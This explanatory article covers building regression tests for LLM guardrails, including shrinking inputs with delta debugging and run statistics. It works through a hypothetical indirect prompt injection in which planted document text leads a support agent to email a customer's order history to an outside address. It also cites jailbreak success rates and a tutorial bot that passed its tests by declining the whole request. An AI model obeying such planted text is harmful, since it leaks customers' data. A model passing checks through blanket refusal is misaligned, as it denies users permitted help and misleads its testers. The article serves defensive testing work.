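# Turning security findings and incidents into repeatable guardrail tests

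## What a guardrail regression case is

A guardrail regression case is a saved test that tries to reproduce a known safety or security failure of an AI application, so that the team responsible can see whether the failure has come back. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers who fix a bug usually also write a small test that reproduces it and rerun it after every later change to the program. They call this a regression test, because a regression is the loss of something that used to work. Applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text in chatbots and AI agents, can have such tests too, but the tests are harder to build and their results are harder to interpret.

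### The application and its guardrails

The model is only one part of an LLM application. The developer writes system instructions that precede every user's message and set out what the application is for and what it must refuse. Many applications also fetch documents while handling a request, from a company database, the web or the user's upload, and add them to the model's input. In an agent, the surrounding software also lets the model call tools. The model's output might trigger a database lookup or an email, the result goes back into the input, and this repeats until the task ends.

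All this material reaches the model as one stretch of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data, so anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces many security weaknesses in LLM applications to this fact in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. A jailbreak is an attack by the user that aims to get past limits on what the model will say, such as its refusals. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the application will later read, and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening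 model to approve it.

A guardrail is any control that limits what an AI application accepts, outputs or does. Safety training makes the model tend to refuse certain requests, and the system instructions can add further rules. Filters, which may be fixed rules or other models, screen inputs and outputs. Permission checks on tools are ordinary program code and can stop an action regardless of the model's output. A guardrail that is too strict turns away harmless requests, which is called over-blocking. A hasty fix for an attack is a common cause.

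### A finding in a support agent

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent that can read uploaded documents, look up orders and send email. A customer uploads a document that someone else wrote and asks a question about it. The document contains planted instructions that tell the agent to send the customer's order history to an address outside the company. The agent answers the question and also sends the email. An outside researcher reproduces this with a test account and reports to the shop that it happened in 7 of 10 tries.

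The forbidden outcome is the result that must not happen, stated so that someone can check it. In this case, it is the agent sending order data to an outside address. A failing run is one in which this happens, and the failure rate is the share of repeated runs that fail, so far 7 in 10. The problem is a finding because the researcher showed it before anyone knew of harm. It would be an incident if the agent had sent a real customer's history to a stranger, because an incident is a guardrail failure in real use that caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

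Either a security finding or an incident can become a regression case, but a team that uses only incidents may wait a long time for one. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for LLM applications, the third year running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

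### Why a closed ticket does not keep the failure away

The shop's developers fix the agent, perhaps by adding a sentence to the system instructions, and close the ticket. The ticket describes one configuration on one day, but the application keeps changing, partly through decisions the shop does not make.

Providers of hosted models can change the model, its safety policies or the system that serves it without changing the model's name. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 coding prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. One model wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect that the provider made an unannounced change. Chance is about as good an explanation, as they partly concede, because there were so few runs and other prompts, repeated unchanged, also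 passed on one try and failed on the next. They write that such updates can also lead to more refusals of requests that an application used to serve, which is over-blocking that the deploying company did not choose.

An announced upgrade is also poor grounds for assuming that an old vulnerability is still fixed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six version changes on six benchmarks. Updates could raise average accuracy and still break individual items that the older model had got right, and no single signal predicted which items would break. Those benchmarks covered multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions, but resistance to attack also varies unevenly between versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two families of automated jailbreak against three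 Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 tests used a different attacker model, which may explain part of the rise.

Other changes come from the product team. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company's coding tool got worse for some users in spring 2026 while the underlying model service was unaffected. The causes were a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them. Although these changes reduced quality rather than safety, similar ones could weaken a guardrail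 that depends on system instructions or on the model's reasoning. A test suite would catch this only if it covered the affected behaviour.

In the support agent, a colleague could reintroduce the vulnerability by letting the agent write to suppliers, without changing the model or its instructions. Agents usually have overlapping permissions. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. Of the 157 projects, 137 had conventional software tests, but only 8 had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or other red-team attacks, which testers mount to find weaknesses. The counts cover public repositories, and commercial teams may keep such tests private.

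The usual remedy is a standing set of cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite that includes previously observed failures and runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or the body of documents changes. For an agent, a change of permissions belongs on that list too. *RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure of how much an update has altered, which a team can estimate on its regression set:

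$$D \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

$D$ is the probability that an update changes the kind of outcome a request gets, such as an answer, an abstention, a referral to a person or an authorised action. To estimate it, the team runs $n$ saved requests through the old and new versions, counts the $k$ requests whose kind of outcome changed, and divides $k$ by $n$. If 6 of 200 change, the estimate is 0.03, and someone has to review those six because some may be improvements. $D$ does not measure what an answer contains, so each case still needs its own check. For example, a proper answer and one that recites another customer's orders both count as answers.

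### Where the analogy with ordinary software breaks down

In conventional software, a fixed input normally gives a fixed output, so one unexpected result is enough to signal a regression. LLMs, however, generate text by random sampling. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a test of an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed in between. In the researcher's count for the support agent, three tries in ten came out clean before anyone had fixed anything. One clean rerun after the fix is therefore weak evidence that it worked, and the number of runs needed for strong evidence depends on the failure rate.

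*CASPER* (2026), following an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues, looks for regressions in groups of related cases instead of single ones. That works well for quality, where an occasional miss is tolerable. It transfers less easily to security, because a group's average can be good even when one of its cases leaks customer data. A leak seen even once in a rerun is a real leak, and someone should investigate it whatever the average.

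There is also seldom one right reply to compare against, because the agent can answer the customer's question in many acceptable ways. Its reply can also look normal even when it has sent the email. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, separates the record of what an agent wrote from the outcome, the state in which it leaves its surroundings. A booking agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The test for the support agent should therefore check the outgoing mail, not the chat window. Huo and colleagues stress that many failures are visible only in the recorded sequence of steps, whereas Anthropic warns against prescribing those steps too closely, since agents often find valid routes that no test author foresaw. The test here can follow both pieces of advice by forbidding one particular email and leaving the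 agent free in how it reaches its answer.

SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, has a reliable fix because programmers can pass the input in a form that the database engine never interprets as a command. David C argues that LLMs offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Blocking known phrases does little when an attacker can keep rewording them. He prefers to limit the damage, and favours a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two developers that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. A permission check that restricts the support agent to the customer's registered email address applies this rule. The check is ordinary code, so an ordinary test can cover it exactly.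 The regression case is still worth keeping, because the planted text may work through another tool that the check does not restrict.

Without such a check, the "bug" is a tendency of the model, and retraining can change which inputs trigger it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how vulnerable pairs of models were to each of several thousand attack prompts. On 2,000 prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, vulnerabilities correlated at only 0.39 for models from the same training run but with different safety data, compared with 0.85 for pairs trained to the same recipe. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, the gap disappeared, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. So changing the safety data can substantially change which prompts succeed, at least for some kinds of attack, even if no developer has touched the fix.

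### The parts of a case

For the support agent, a complete regression case would hold the following.

- Input: the customer's question and the uploaded document, cut down to what the failure needs, for instance by delta debugging, which removes pieces and reruns the rest.
- Context and settings: the system instructions, model version and sampling settings, the tools the agent holds and the data within its reach.
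- Forbidden outcome: order data goes to an address outside the company.
- Check: a program that searches the test system's outgoing mail for such a message. In other cases the check may be a simple rule or a judging model.
- Benign twin: a harmless request that closely resembles the failing one, such as a return form that asks for a confirmation to the customer's own address. The fixed agent must still serve it.
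- Provenance: where the case came from, what it failed on, what fixed it and who confirmed the fix.

Teams are most likely to leave out the benign twin. *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial from the testing company Giskard, shows what can happen when a test covers the benign side poorly. It begins with a deliberately weak shop bot that lets pasted text take over its replies. The first repair is stricter system instructions, but on replay the judging model still marks the injection scenario as failing. The tutorial then builds a permanent test with fixed attack text and two checks in program code. The reply must not contain a marker phrase that the planted text demands, and it must be longer than 40 characters so that a bot cannot pass with a curt refusal.

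The repaired bot passed both by declining the whole request and listing, at sufficient length, the topics it could help with. It never produced the summary the customer had asked for. Giskard acknowledges this and suggests a stricter check on the content of the answer. A benign twin would add a second safeguard, since a bot that has learned to decline every request of this form would decline the harmless one too. Anthropic had a similar problem when it built tests for web search. A suite that rewards searching when it is needed, but includes no cases where it is unnecessary, tends to produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

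There are four kinds of evidence on how well such cases work. Theory can establish what a shrinking procedure guarantees and how much can be concluded from a given number of clean runs, as long as its assumptions hold for a random system. Controlled experiments measure the effect of changing one thing at a time, but only on the models and attacks the researchers chose. Surveys of reporting channels show what companies ask reporters to supply, and therefore what information a team usually starts with. Published case reports are closest to practice. They describe what went wrong in a real product and what its maker changed, although the maker often decides how much to disclose.

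## The theory of shrinking a failing input

Much of a reported input usually has nothing to do with the failure. The document that misled the shop's support agent might run to several pages, of which only two sentences matter. To shrink it, a developer deletes part of the document, runs the agent on the rest, and keeps the deletion if the forbidden outcome still occurs. A program can automate these steps. The methods come from ordinary software testing, so most of the theory assumes that the program being tested behaves the same way every time.

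### Why a smaller input is worth having

A short failing input shows developers where to look. If two sentences are enough to make an agent send out a customer's orders, developers don't have to study the other three pages of the input. *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of the online software testing textbook The Fuzzing Book, says that short inputs also tend to run faster, are easier to pass on, and make duplicates visible. Five reports that look different may all shrink to the same two sentences, in which case one fix may well resolve all five. Running cost matters more for LLM applications than for most software, since providers generally charge by the amount of text and a team may rerun a saved case hundreds of times.

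Shrinking also removes private data. A customer's document may contain a name, a home address and a complaint about a late parcel, and the search deletes most of this because it isn't needed to reproduce the failure. If a private detail is needed, someone has to replace it with invented data and check that the new version still triggers the failure.

Some evidence suggests that short inputs help with the repair itself. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked language models to repair 200 faulty competition programs and gave them an input that exposed each fault. These inputs had a median size of about 1 MB, and automatic shrinking cut them by 89.1% on average. Showing the models the shortened input instead of the full one raised the share of programs repaired within ten attempts by up to 53.8% in relative terms. Few documents uploaded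 to a support agent are close to 1 MB, so the benefit there is probably smaller.

### The ddmin algorithm

In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports and recruited volunteers to simplify them by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this work in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* with an algorithm called ddmin, short for minimising delta debugging. The algorithm needs an input that fails, a way to divide that input into pieces such as lines or sentences, and a check for whether a run failed. The search groups neighbouring pieces into $n$ blocks and proceeds as follows.

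```
start with the full failing input and n = 2
while the input has more than one piece:
    divide the input into n blocks of about equal size
    if some block fails on its own:
        keep only that block; set n = 2
    else if the input still fails without some block:
        delete that block; set n = max(n - 1, 2)
    else if n is smaller than the number of pieces:
        double n, but not beyond the number of pieces
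    else:
        stop
return the input
```

The search starts with halves because keeping only a failing half discards the most input in one test. If neither half fails alone, the failure needs something from each, and the algorithm divides the input more finely. Deleting a small block is more likely to preserve the failure than deleting a large one, but it removes less of the input. After a successful deletion, the algorithm reduces the number of blocks, $n$, by one, which keeps the remaining blocks the same size. Going back to two blocks would make the search repeat the coarse divisions.

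Zeller and Hildebrandt tried ddmin on a real Mozilla crash. A user had reported that the browser crashed after he opened a search page and printed it twice to a file with particular margins. A recording of the session contained 95 user actions, and the page had 896 lines of HTML. In 82 test runs, ddmin cut the actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. The margins and file name the user had described made no difference. Another 57 runs cut the page to a single line, and a further pass over the characters of that line left only the opening tag of a selection menu. The bug report could then be shortened to "printing a selection menu crashes the browser."

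### A worked search

ddmin can skip testing blocks on their own. Hodován and Kiss (2016) pointed out in *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm* that ddmin's guarantee about its result depends only on the deletions, and that a block from the middle of a structured file rarely means anything by itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a deletion-only version in *DDOR* on prompts that language models had wrongly refused.

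The same version works for the support agent. Suppose the planted document has eight sentences. Sentence 3 tells the agent to collect the customer's order history, sentence 6 gives the outside address, and the rest is padding. Suppose for now that the agent sends the data if and only if it reads both sentences 3 and 6. If each sentence is one piece, the search runs like this.

| Test | Blocks | Deleted | Left | Fails? |
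|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no (same as test 1) |
| 5 | 3 | 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no |
| 6 | 3 | 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes |
| 7 | 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | no |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 3, 5, 6 | yes |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 5, 6 | no (same as test 7) |
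| 12 | 3 | 5 | 3, 6 | yes |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no |
| 14 | 2 | 6 | 3 | no |

The search ends after 14 tests with sentences 3 and 6, because removing either one makes the failure disappear. A program that stores its results can skip tests 4 and 11, so it needs only 12. The full algorithm would need 16 different tests on this document, since it would also test blocks on their own, such as sentences 7 and 8. Hodován and Kiss measured a larger reduction on six inputs that triggered errors in real browser engines, where testing only deletions took 35% to 40% fewer tests and produced the same final inputs.

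Zeller and Hildebrandt also describe a related algorithm, dd, which shrinks a failing input while growing a clean one, until the two differ as little as possible. On the Mozilla line, dd narrowed the difference to one character in seven tests. The clean version is a useful starting point for a benign twin, but a person has to rewrite it as something a real customer might upload, because it may still be an attack that happens not to work. Without sentence 6, for instance, the document still tells the agent to collect someone's orders.

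### Why 1-minimal is weaker than shortest

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, which means that it fails but stops failing if any single remaining piece goes. If $c$ is the set of remaining pieces, the condition is

$$c \text{ fails, and } c \setminus \{p\} \text{ does not fail, for every piece } p \in c$$

This follows because the search stops only when every block is a single piece and every deletion has made the failure disappear.

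A shorter failing input may still exist, because two pieces that cannot be removed separately can sometimes be removed together. Suppose an uploaded web page has an opening tag and a closing tag, and the agent's document reader rejects any page that has only one of them. Deleting just one tag stops the failure, but only because the page never reaches the agent. Both tags therefore stay in the result unless the algorithm at some point tries deleting a block that contains both.

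*Evaluation of the fixed-point iteration of minimizing delta debugging* (Vince and Kiss, 2024) describes a short program that still contained an unused function after ddmin had shrunk it. By the time ddmin removed the function's last use, it was deleting only single lines, and deleting any one line of the function made the code invalid. A second run, which started again with large blocks, removed the whole function. With lines as pieces, rerunning ddmin until nothing changed made the results on the paper's test programs another 48% smaller on average. Rerunning also takes more tests. In an earlier experiment by Vince and Kiss, which used characters as pieces, the results were 68% smaller but took 111% more tests.

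To be sure of finding the shortest failing input, a program would in general have to try every combination of pieces. The eight sentences have 256 combinations, and forty would have more than a trillion. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) describes the problem as NP-complete, one of a large class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

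An input can also have several 1-minimal versions, and the order of the tests determines which one shrinking produces. When Hodován and Kiss ran tests in parallel, the order varied, and one browser input shrank to anywhere from 19 to 23 lines. Two teams may therefore shrink the same report correctly but save different cases. Shrinking is also less useful for finding duplicates, since two reports of the same bug can shrink to different inputs.

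### How many tests the search takes

The best case is an input with one guilty piece that causes the failure wherever it appears. One half of the input then always fails, and the search works like looking up a word in a dictionary. For an input of $m$ pieces, the number of tests $t$ is at most

$$t \le 2\log_2 m$$

In the worst case the full algorithm learns nothing until every block is a single piece, which costs $4m$ tests. After that, only the last deletion it tries in each round succeeds, so it removes one piece at a time, for another $m^2 - m$ tests. The total is

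$$t = m^2 + 3m$$

For eight sentences, the bounds are 6 and 88. For a 200-word document split into single words, they are 15 and 40,600.

Zeller and Hildebrandt saw inputs shrink both quickly and slowly. A million random characters that crashed a graphics program shrank to one character in 24 tests. A 755-character program that crashed a compiler lost three quarters of its length in the first two tests, but took another 731 to reach 77 characters. In the worst example, an input for a text-analysis tool shrank to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, and removing one more character took over 10,000 tests.

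Zeller and Hildebrandt recommended building simplification into automated testing, so that it runs every time a test fails. This is practical when a test takes a fraction of a second. A test of an agent can take minutes and costs money, so a team may prefer to shrink only the cases it intends to keep and limit the number of tests. Stopping early does little harm, because the team still has an input that failed, and most of the shrinking has often happened by then. The team loses only the guarantee that the input is 1-minimal.

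### What the search assumes

Tao and Xue write that delta debugging assumes monotonicity, unambiguity and consistency, and that these assumptions often do not hold even for ordinary programs. Language models can violate all three, and each violation has different consequences.

Monotonicity means that once a deletion has stopped the failure, deleting more never brings it back. In symbols, if $S$ does not fail and $S' \subseteq S$, then $S'$ does not fail. For example, sentence 2 of the planted document might be so blatant that an input filter would normally block the document, but sentence 5 disguises it as part of a returns form. Deleting sentence 5 exposes sentence 2 to the filter and stops the failure. Deleting sentence 2 as well brings the failure back, so monotonicity does not hold. Interactions like this can slow the search down or lead it to a longer result. The result is still guaranteed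 to be 1-minimal, because the final round tries deleting each remaining piece on its own.

Violations of monotonicity matter more for faster methods that skip tests. Tao and Xue's tool uses past results to estimate how far monotonicity holds for an input, and skips tests accordingly. It cut processing time by 59% compared with an established tool for shrinking programs. When the input is a prompt, a skipped test is more likely to be one that would have failed.

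Unambiguity means that the failure has one cause. Formally, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ both fail, then their intersection, $S_1 \cap S_2$, fails too. A document with two planted instructions violates this if either one is enough to make the agent send the data. The search will delete one instruction and keep the other. If the developers then write a fix around the one that is left, the deleted one may still work. Zeller and Hildebrandt had a milder form of this problem, because the Mozilla page contained several selection menus and ddmin kept only one. They advised fixing the bug, repeating the test, and shrinking again if the failure persists. The team needs the original document to do this, which is a good reason to keep it, under suitable access controls, until the fix is confirmed.

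Consistency means that every test has a definite answer, yes or no. But an agent's run may time out, or a judging model may return an uninterpretable verdict. Random sampling also makes a single run unreliable, so each answer has to rest on several runs. Zeller and Hildebrandt allowed for a third answer, "unresolved", which ddmin treats like a clean result, so the block stays in. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, adapted this to language models while shrinking the worked examples inside a prompt. If a shortened prompt gave the right output once but not on a second try, they counted it as unresolved. This leaves some unnecessary text in the result, which is better than producing a shorter case that seldom fails and is therefore nearly useless as a test.

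### Slippage

Even when every test gives a definite answer, the search can switch from one failure to another, so that the reduced input fails for a different reason than the original. This is called slippage, and it happens because the search preserves only what the check tests. *Delta Debugging*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the example of shrinking a program that crashes a compiler. If the check accepts any compiler error, the program may shrink to a meaningless fragment with a syntax error.

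Zeller and Hildebrandt found that the definition of a failure can change which bug a shrunken input triggers. They fed random characters to standard Unix programs and shrank the inputs that caused crashes, at first counting any crash as the failure. One 1,000-character input for a text formatter shrank to 2 characters, but these triggered a different bug from the original input. They then required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, reached through the same chain of function calls, and counted any other crash as unresolved. Under this stricter test, the input shrank to 60 characters.

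The reasons behind an output are harder to inspect in neural networks. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) took models trained to detect vulnerable code and shrank the code samples for as long as the model still called them vulnerable. A conventional analysis tool showed that the reduced samples often no longer contained the vulnerability. The models had originally found well over 90% of the vulnerable samples, but only around 60% when a detection counted only if the reduced sample still contained the bug. Suneja and colleagues conclude that the models had probably learned to recognise irrelevant features. Some of the drop could also be slippage, since a model may respond to the real bug in the full sample and to something else in the reduced one. Under either explanation, the same verdict on a reduced sample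 is poor evidence that the original bug is still there.

For the support agent, the check should test for the original forbidden outcome. If it only tests whether the agent sent an email, the search could delete the planted instructions and keep a customer's request for a confirmation, which the agent is right to answer. The search could drift in a similar way if a judging model only decides whether a reply "looks unsafe". A better check looks for an outgoing email that contains a made-up order number found only in the test account and is addressed to the outside address in the planted document.

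A check can also be too strict. Zeller and Hildebrandt warn that more precision always means a longer result. If the check also required the same wording in the email, or the same sequence of tool calls, the search would have to keep text that affects only those details. It can make sense to use a strict check for shrinking and a broader one for the saved case. During the search, the team wants to reproduce the same failure, so it helps to check for the exact address. Afterwards, the team wants the saved case to catch order data going to any outside address.

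No check on the outcome rules out slippage, because the agent could send the same data to the same address for a new reason. Zhou and colleagues discuss this problem for wrongly refused prompts. In one of their examples, a model refuses to explain how to kill a background process, and the search isolates the word "kill". A model might refuse that word on its own because it sounds like a threat, which has little to do with the original question. They therefore claim only that such a fragment is sufficient to trigger a refusal, not that it is the only cause. They also reword the fragment in the full prompt and leave the rest unchanged. If the model then answers, the fragment mattered in the original too. A team can run a similar check on the support agent by deleting sentences 3 and 6 from the original document and confirming that the rest is harmless.

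### Following the structure of the input

Plain ddmin ignores the structure of an input, so it works badly when the pieces it deletes depend on each other. The Fuzzing Book demonstrates this with the expression `1 + (2 * 3)` and a program that fails on any valid arithmetic expression containing brackets. With single characters as pieces, ddmin ran 21 tests and deleted nothing, because every deletion it tried produced invalid arithmetic. A method that followed the structure of the expression reduced it to `(3)` in five tests.

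Hierarchical delta debugging generalizes this idea. It represents the input as a tree, with larger parts above their components, and runs ddmin on one level at a time from the top down. Deleting a part also deletes everything beneath it. Repeating the whole pass until nothing changes gives a result that *WDD* (2024) defines as 1-tree-minimal, meaning that deleting any single part at any level would make the failure disappear.

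The natural levels for shrinking an LLM application's input are conversation turns, documents, sentences and finally words. The search should delete some parts together. If it deletes a customer's question but leaves the agent's answer, the model receives a conversation that could never have happened. A tool's result without the call that produced it is equally unrealistic, and the model's API may reject it.

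Zhou and colleagues delete whole sentences first, and delete words only when a single sentence is left, so that most of the prompts they test are readable. Their rule would stop too early for the support agent, whose failure takes two sentences to trigger. The team could then delete words from each sentence in turn while keeping the other fixed.

Starting with large parts also saves tests. If each of the eight sentences has 25 words, a search that begins with single words takes at most 40,600 tests. Searching by sentence first takes at most 88 tests, and searching the 50 words in the two remaining sentences takes at most 2,650, for a total of 2,738. Nearly all of these tests are still at the word level, and it is often sensible to skip that level. A case made of complete sentences is easier to understand, and deleting words can turn a realistic attack into a string that no attacker would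 write and that only one version of the model responds to.

### Shrinking the surroundings

The input is only part of what produces a failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt apply delta debugging to anything that can change and affect the result, including a program's settings. The compiler they tested crashed only when optimising code, and it had 31 options for adjusting the optimisation. The crash disappeared when all 31 were switched on. A search of seven tests found one option that prevented the crash, another seven tests found a second, and the other 29 together made no difference.

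A team can cut down an agent's surroundings in the same way, by deleting tools, retrieved documents and parts of the system instructions. If the support agent has twelve tools and the failure still occurs without nine of them, the remaining three, say the document reader, the order lookup and email, show the route the data takes. Deleting retrieved documents shows whether the planted one causes the failure alone or only in combination with something in the company's own database. The saved case also becomes easier to run, because the test system has fewer parts to imitate.

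An automatic search that shrinks a failing input should leave guardrail instructions, filters and permission checks unchanged. A rule against following commands in documents, for example, makes the failure less likely, so the search will readily delete it. The resulting case would fail in an application no customer uses. A team may still want to shrink the other instructions to understand the failure, but it should confirm that the final input still fails under the complete production settings before saving it.

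The compiler example also suggests running the search in reverse, to find which added control prevents the failure. This can produce candidate fixes, though not necessarily good ones. The first compiler option Zeller and Hildebrandt found prevented the failure, but they rejected it as a workaround because it could change what the compiled program did. Taking email away from the support agent would stop the leak, but the agent would then fail a benign twin that asks for a confirmation email.

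## The arithmetic of repeated runs

Because an LLM application's behaviour varies from run to run, it helps to think of a case as a biased coin. Each run is a toss that comes up "failing" with probability $p$, the true failure rate, which nobody knows. If $p$ stays the same and the runs don't influence each other, the probability of exactly $k$ failing runs in $n$ is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

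Here $p^k$ is the chance that $k$ particular runs all fail, $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that the others are all clean, and the first factor counts the ways to pick which $k$ runs fail. The formula is enough to work out how many runs a team needs and how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

### Confirming a report

When a report arrives, the team first tries to see the failure for itself. The chance of missing it in $n$ runs is the chance that every run is clean:

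$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 50% of runs, the reproduction rate that OpenAI asks for in some reports, five runs will miss it about 3% of the time. If it occurs in 20% of runs, five runs will miss it about 33% of the time. Five runs without a failure are therefore a fair reason to doubt a reported rate of 50%, but a poor reason to doubt a failure that the reporter saw in one try out of five. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a tester needs 14 runs at a rate of 20%, 29 at 10% and 299 at 1%.

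Some failures are far rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output that appears once in a million tries. Ten tries per prompt will almost never reveal it.

Reproducing a failure does not establish its exact rate either. The researcher saw the support agent leak data in 7 of 10 tries, and the true rate could be from 35% to 93% at 95% confidence, by the standard exact method (Clopper-Pearson). This interval excludes any rate at which the chance of seven or more leaks in ten tries, or the chance of seven or fewer, is below 2.5%.

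### Confirming a fix

Suppose the shop's developers change the agent and run the case ten more times, and no run fails. Chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. Seven of the 20 runs failed, all of them before the change. If the change had no effect, all 77,520 ways of arranging seven failures among 20 runs would be equally likely. Only 120 of them put all seven in the first ten runs, a probability of about 0.15%. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

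Rarer failures need many more runs. If the researcher had seen 2 failing runs in 10, ten clean runs after the fix would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce that split 24% of the time. Even larger samples can be inconclusive. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under another. Fisher's two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.116 for this sixfold difference, or 0.579 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

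Evidence of improvement is also different from evidence that the problem has gone. To find the highest rate that $n$ clean runs still allow at 95% confidence, set the chance of $n$ clean runs to 5% and solve for the rate:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this bound. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small rates

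$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean runs, none failing | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Ten clean runs thus leave room for a failure rate of nearly 26%. An agent that leaked data about a quarter of the time would still produce ten clean runs in a row about once in 20 attempts, though this doesn't make a rate that high likely. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean runs, and no number of clean runs can rule out every rate above zero.

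*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to harmful outputs from a single fixed prompt. These intervals split the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so ten clean runs give an upper limit of 31%. The one-sided bound suits a fix better, since the team only needs an upper limit. Results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt produced no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound from clean runs therefore applies only to the settings the team tested, which should be the ones customers get.

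Nazeri and colleagues also offer a way to study failures too rare for ordinary sampling. Their program explores possible continuations of a prompt, steers towards harmful ones and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The failure rate cannot be lower than this total. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of hosted models rarely have.

### Shrinking with random answers

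When failures are random, a team that shrinks an input needs a rule for accepting deletions. The simplest is to run the shortened input once and accept the deletion if that run fails. A stricter rule is to run it five times and accept the deletion if at least three runs fail. Suppose one deletion removes only padding and leaves the failure rate at 70%, while another removes something important and lowers it to 20%.

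| Rule | Accepts at a 70% rate | Accepts at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must fail | 70% | 20% |
| At least three of five runs fail | 84% | 6% |
| At least one of five runs fails | 99.8% | 67% |

The three-of-five rule does better than a single run in both columns. The last rule, which amounts to retrying until something fails, accepts two thirds of the deletions that ruin the case.

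Wrongly accepting a deletion is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because ddmin never restores text. A wrong rejection leaves some padding in the input, which the search may try to delete again later in smaller blocks. The search makes many attempts, so even an unlikely mistake has many chances to happen. If it tries ten separate deletions that would each lower the rate to 20%, the one-run rule accepts at least one of them 89% of the time. The three-of-five rule still does so 45% of the time.

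After such a mistake, the damaged input becomes the new starting point. A further deletion that lowers the failure rate from 20% to 10% has a one in ten chance of being accepted under the one-run rule, which doesn't compare the new rate with the original 70%. The search can therefore drift towards an input that hardly ever fails. It also becomes worse at removing padding, since even a harmless deletion now usually gives a clean run and is rejected. The final case may be unreliable and longer than necessary. It is also misleading as a regression case, because at a 20% failure rate, five runs will all come out clean about a third of the time even if nothing has been fixed.

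Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, guard against drift by comparing each shortened input with the original. They worked on a lift-dispatching system and a small driving robot, both of which behave differently from run to run. Their basic method runs each shortened input 30 times and uses Fisher's test to check that it doesn't fail significantly less often than the original. With few runs, almost any two failure rates look compatible. For instance, 4 failures in 5 runs is not significantly different from 1 in 5.

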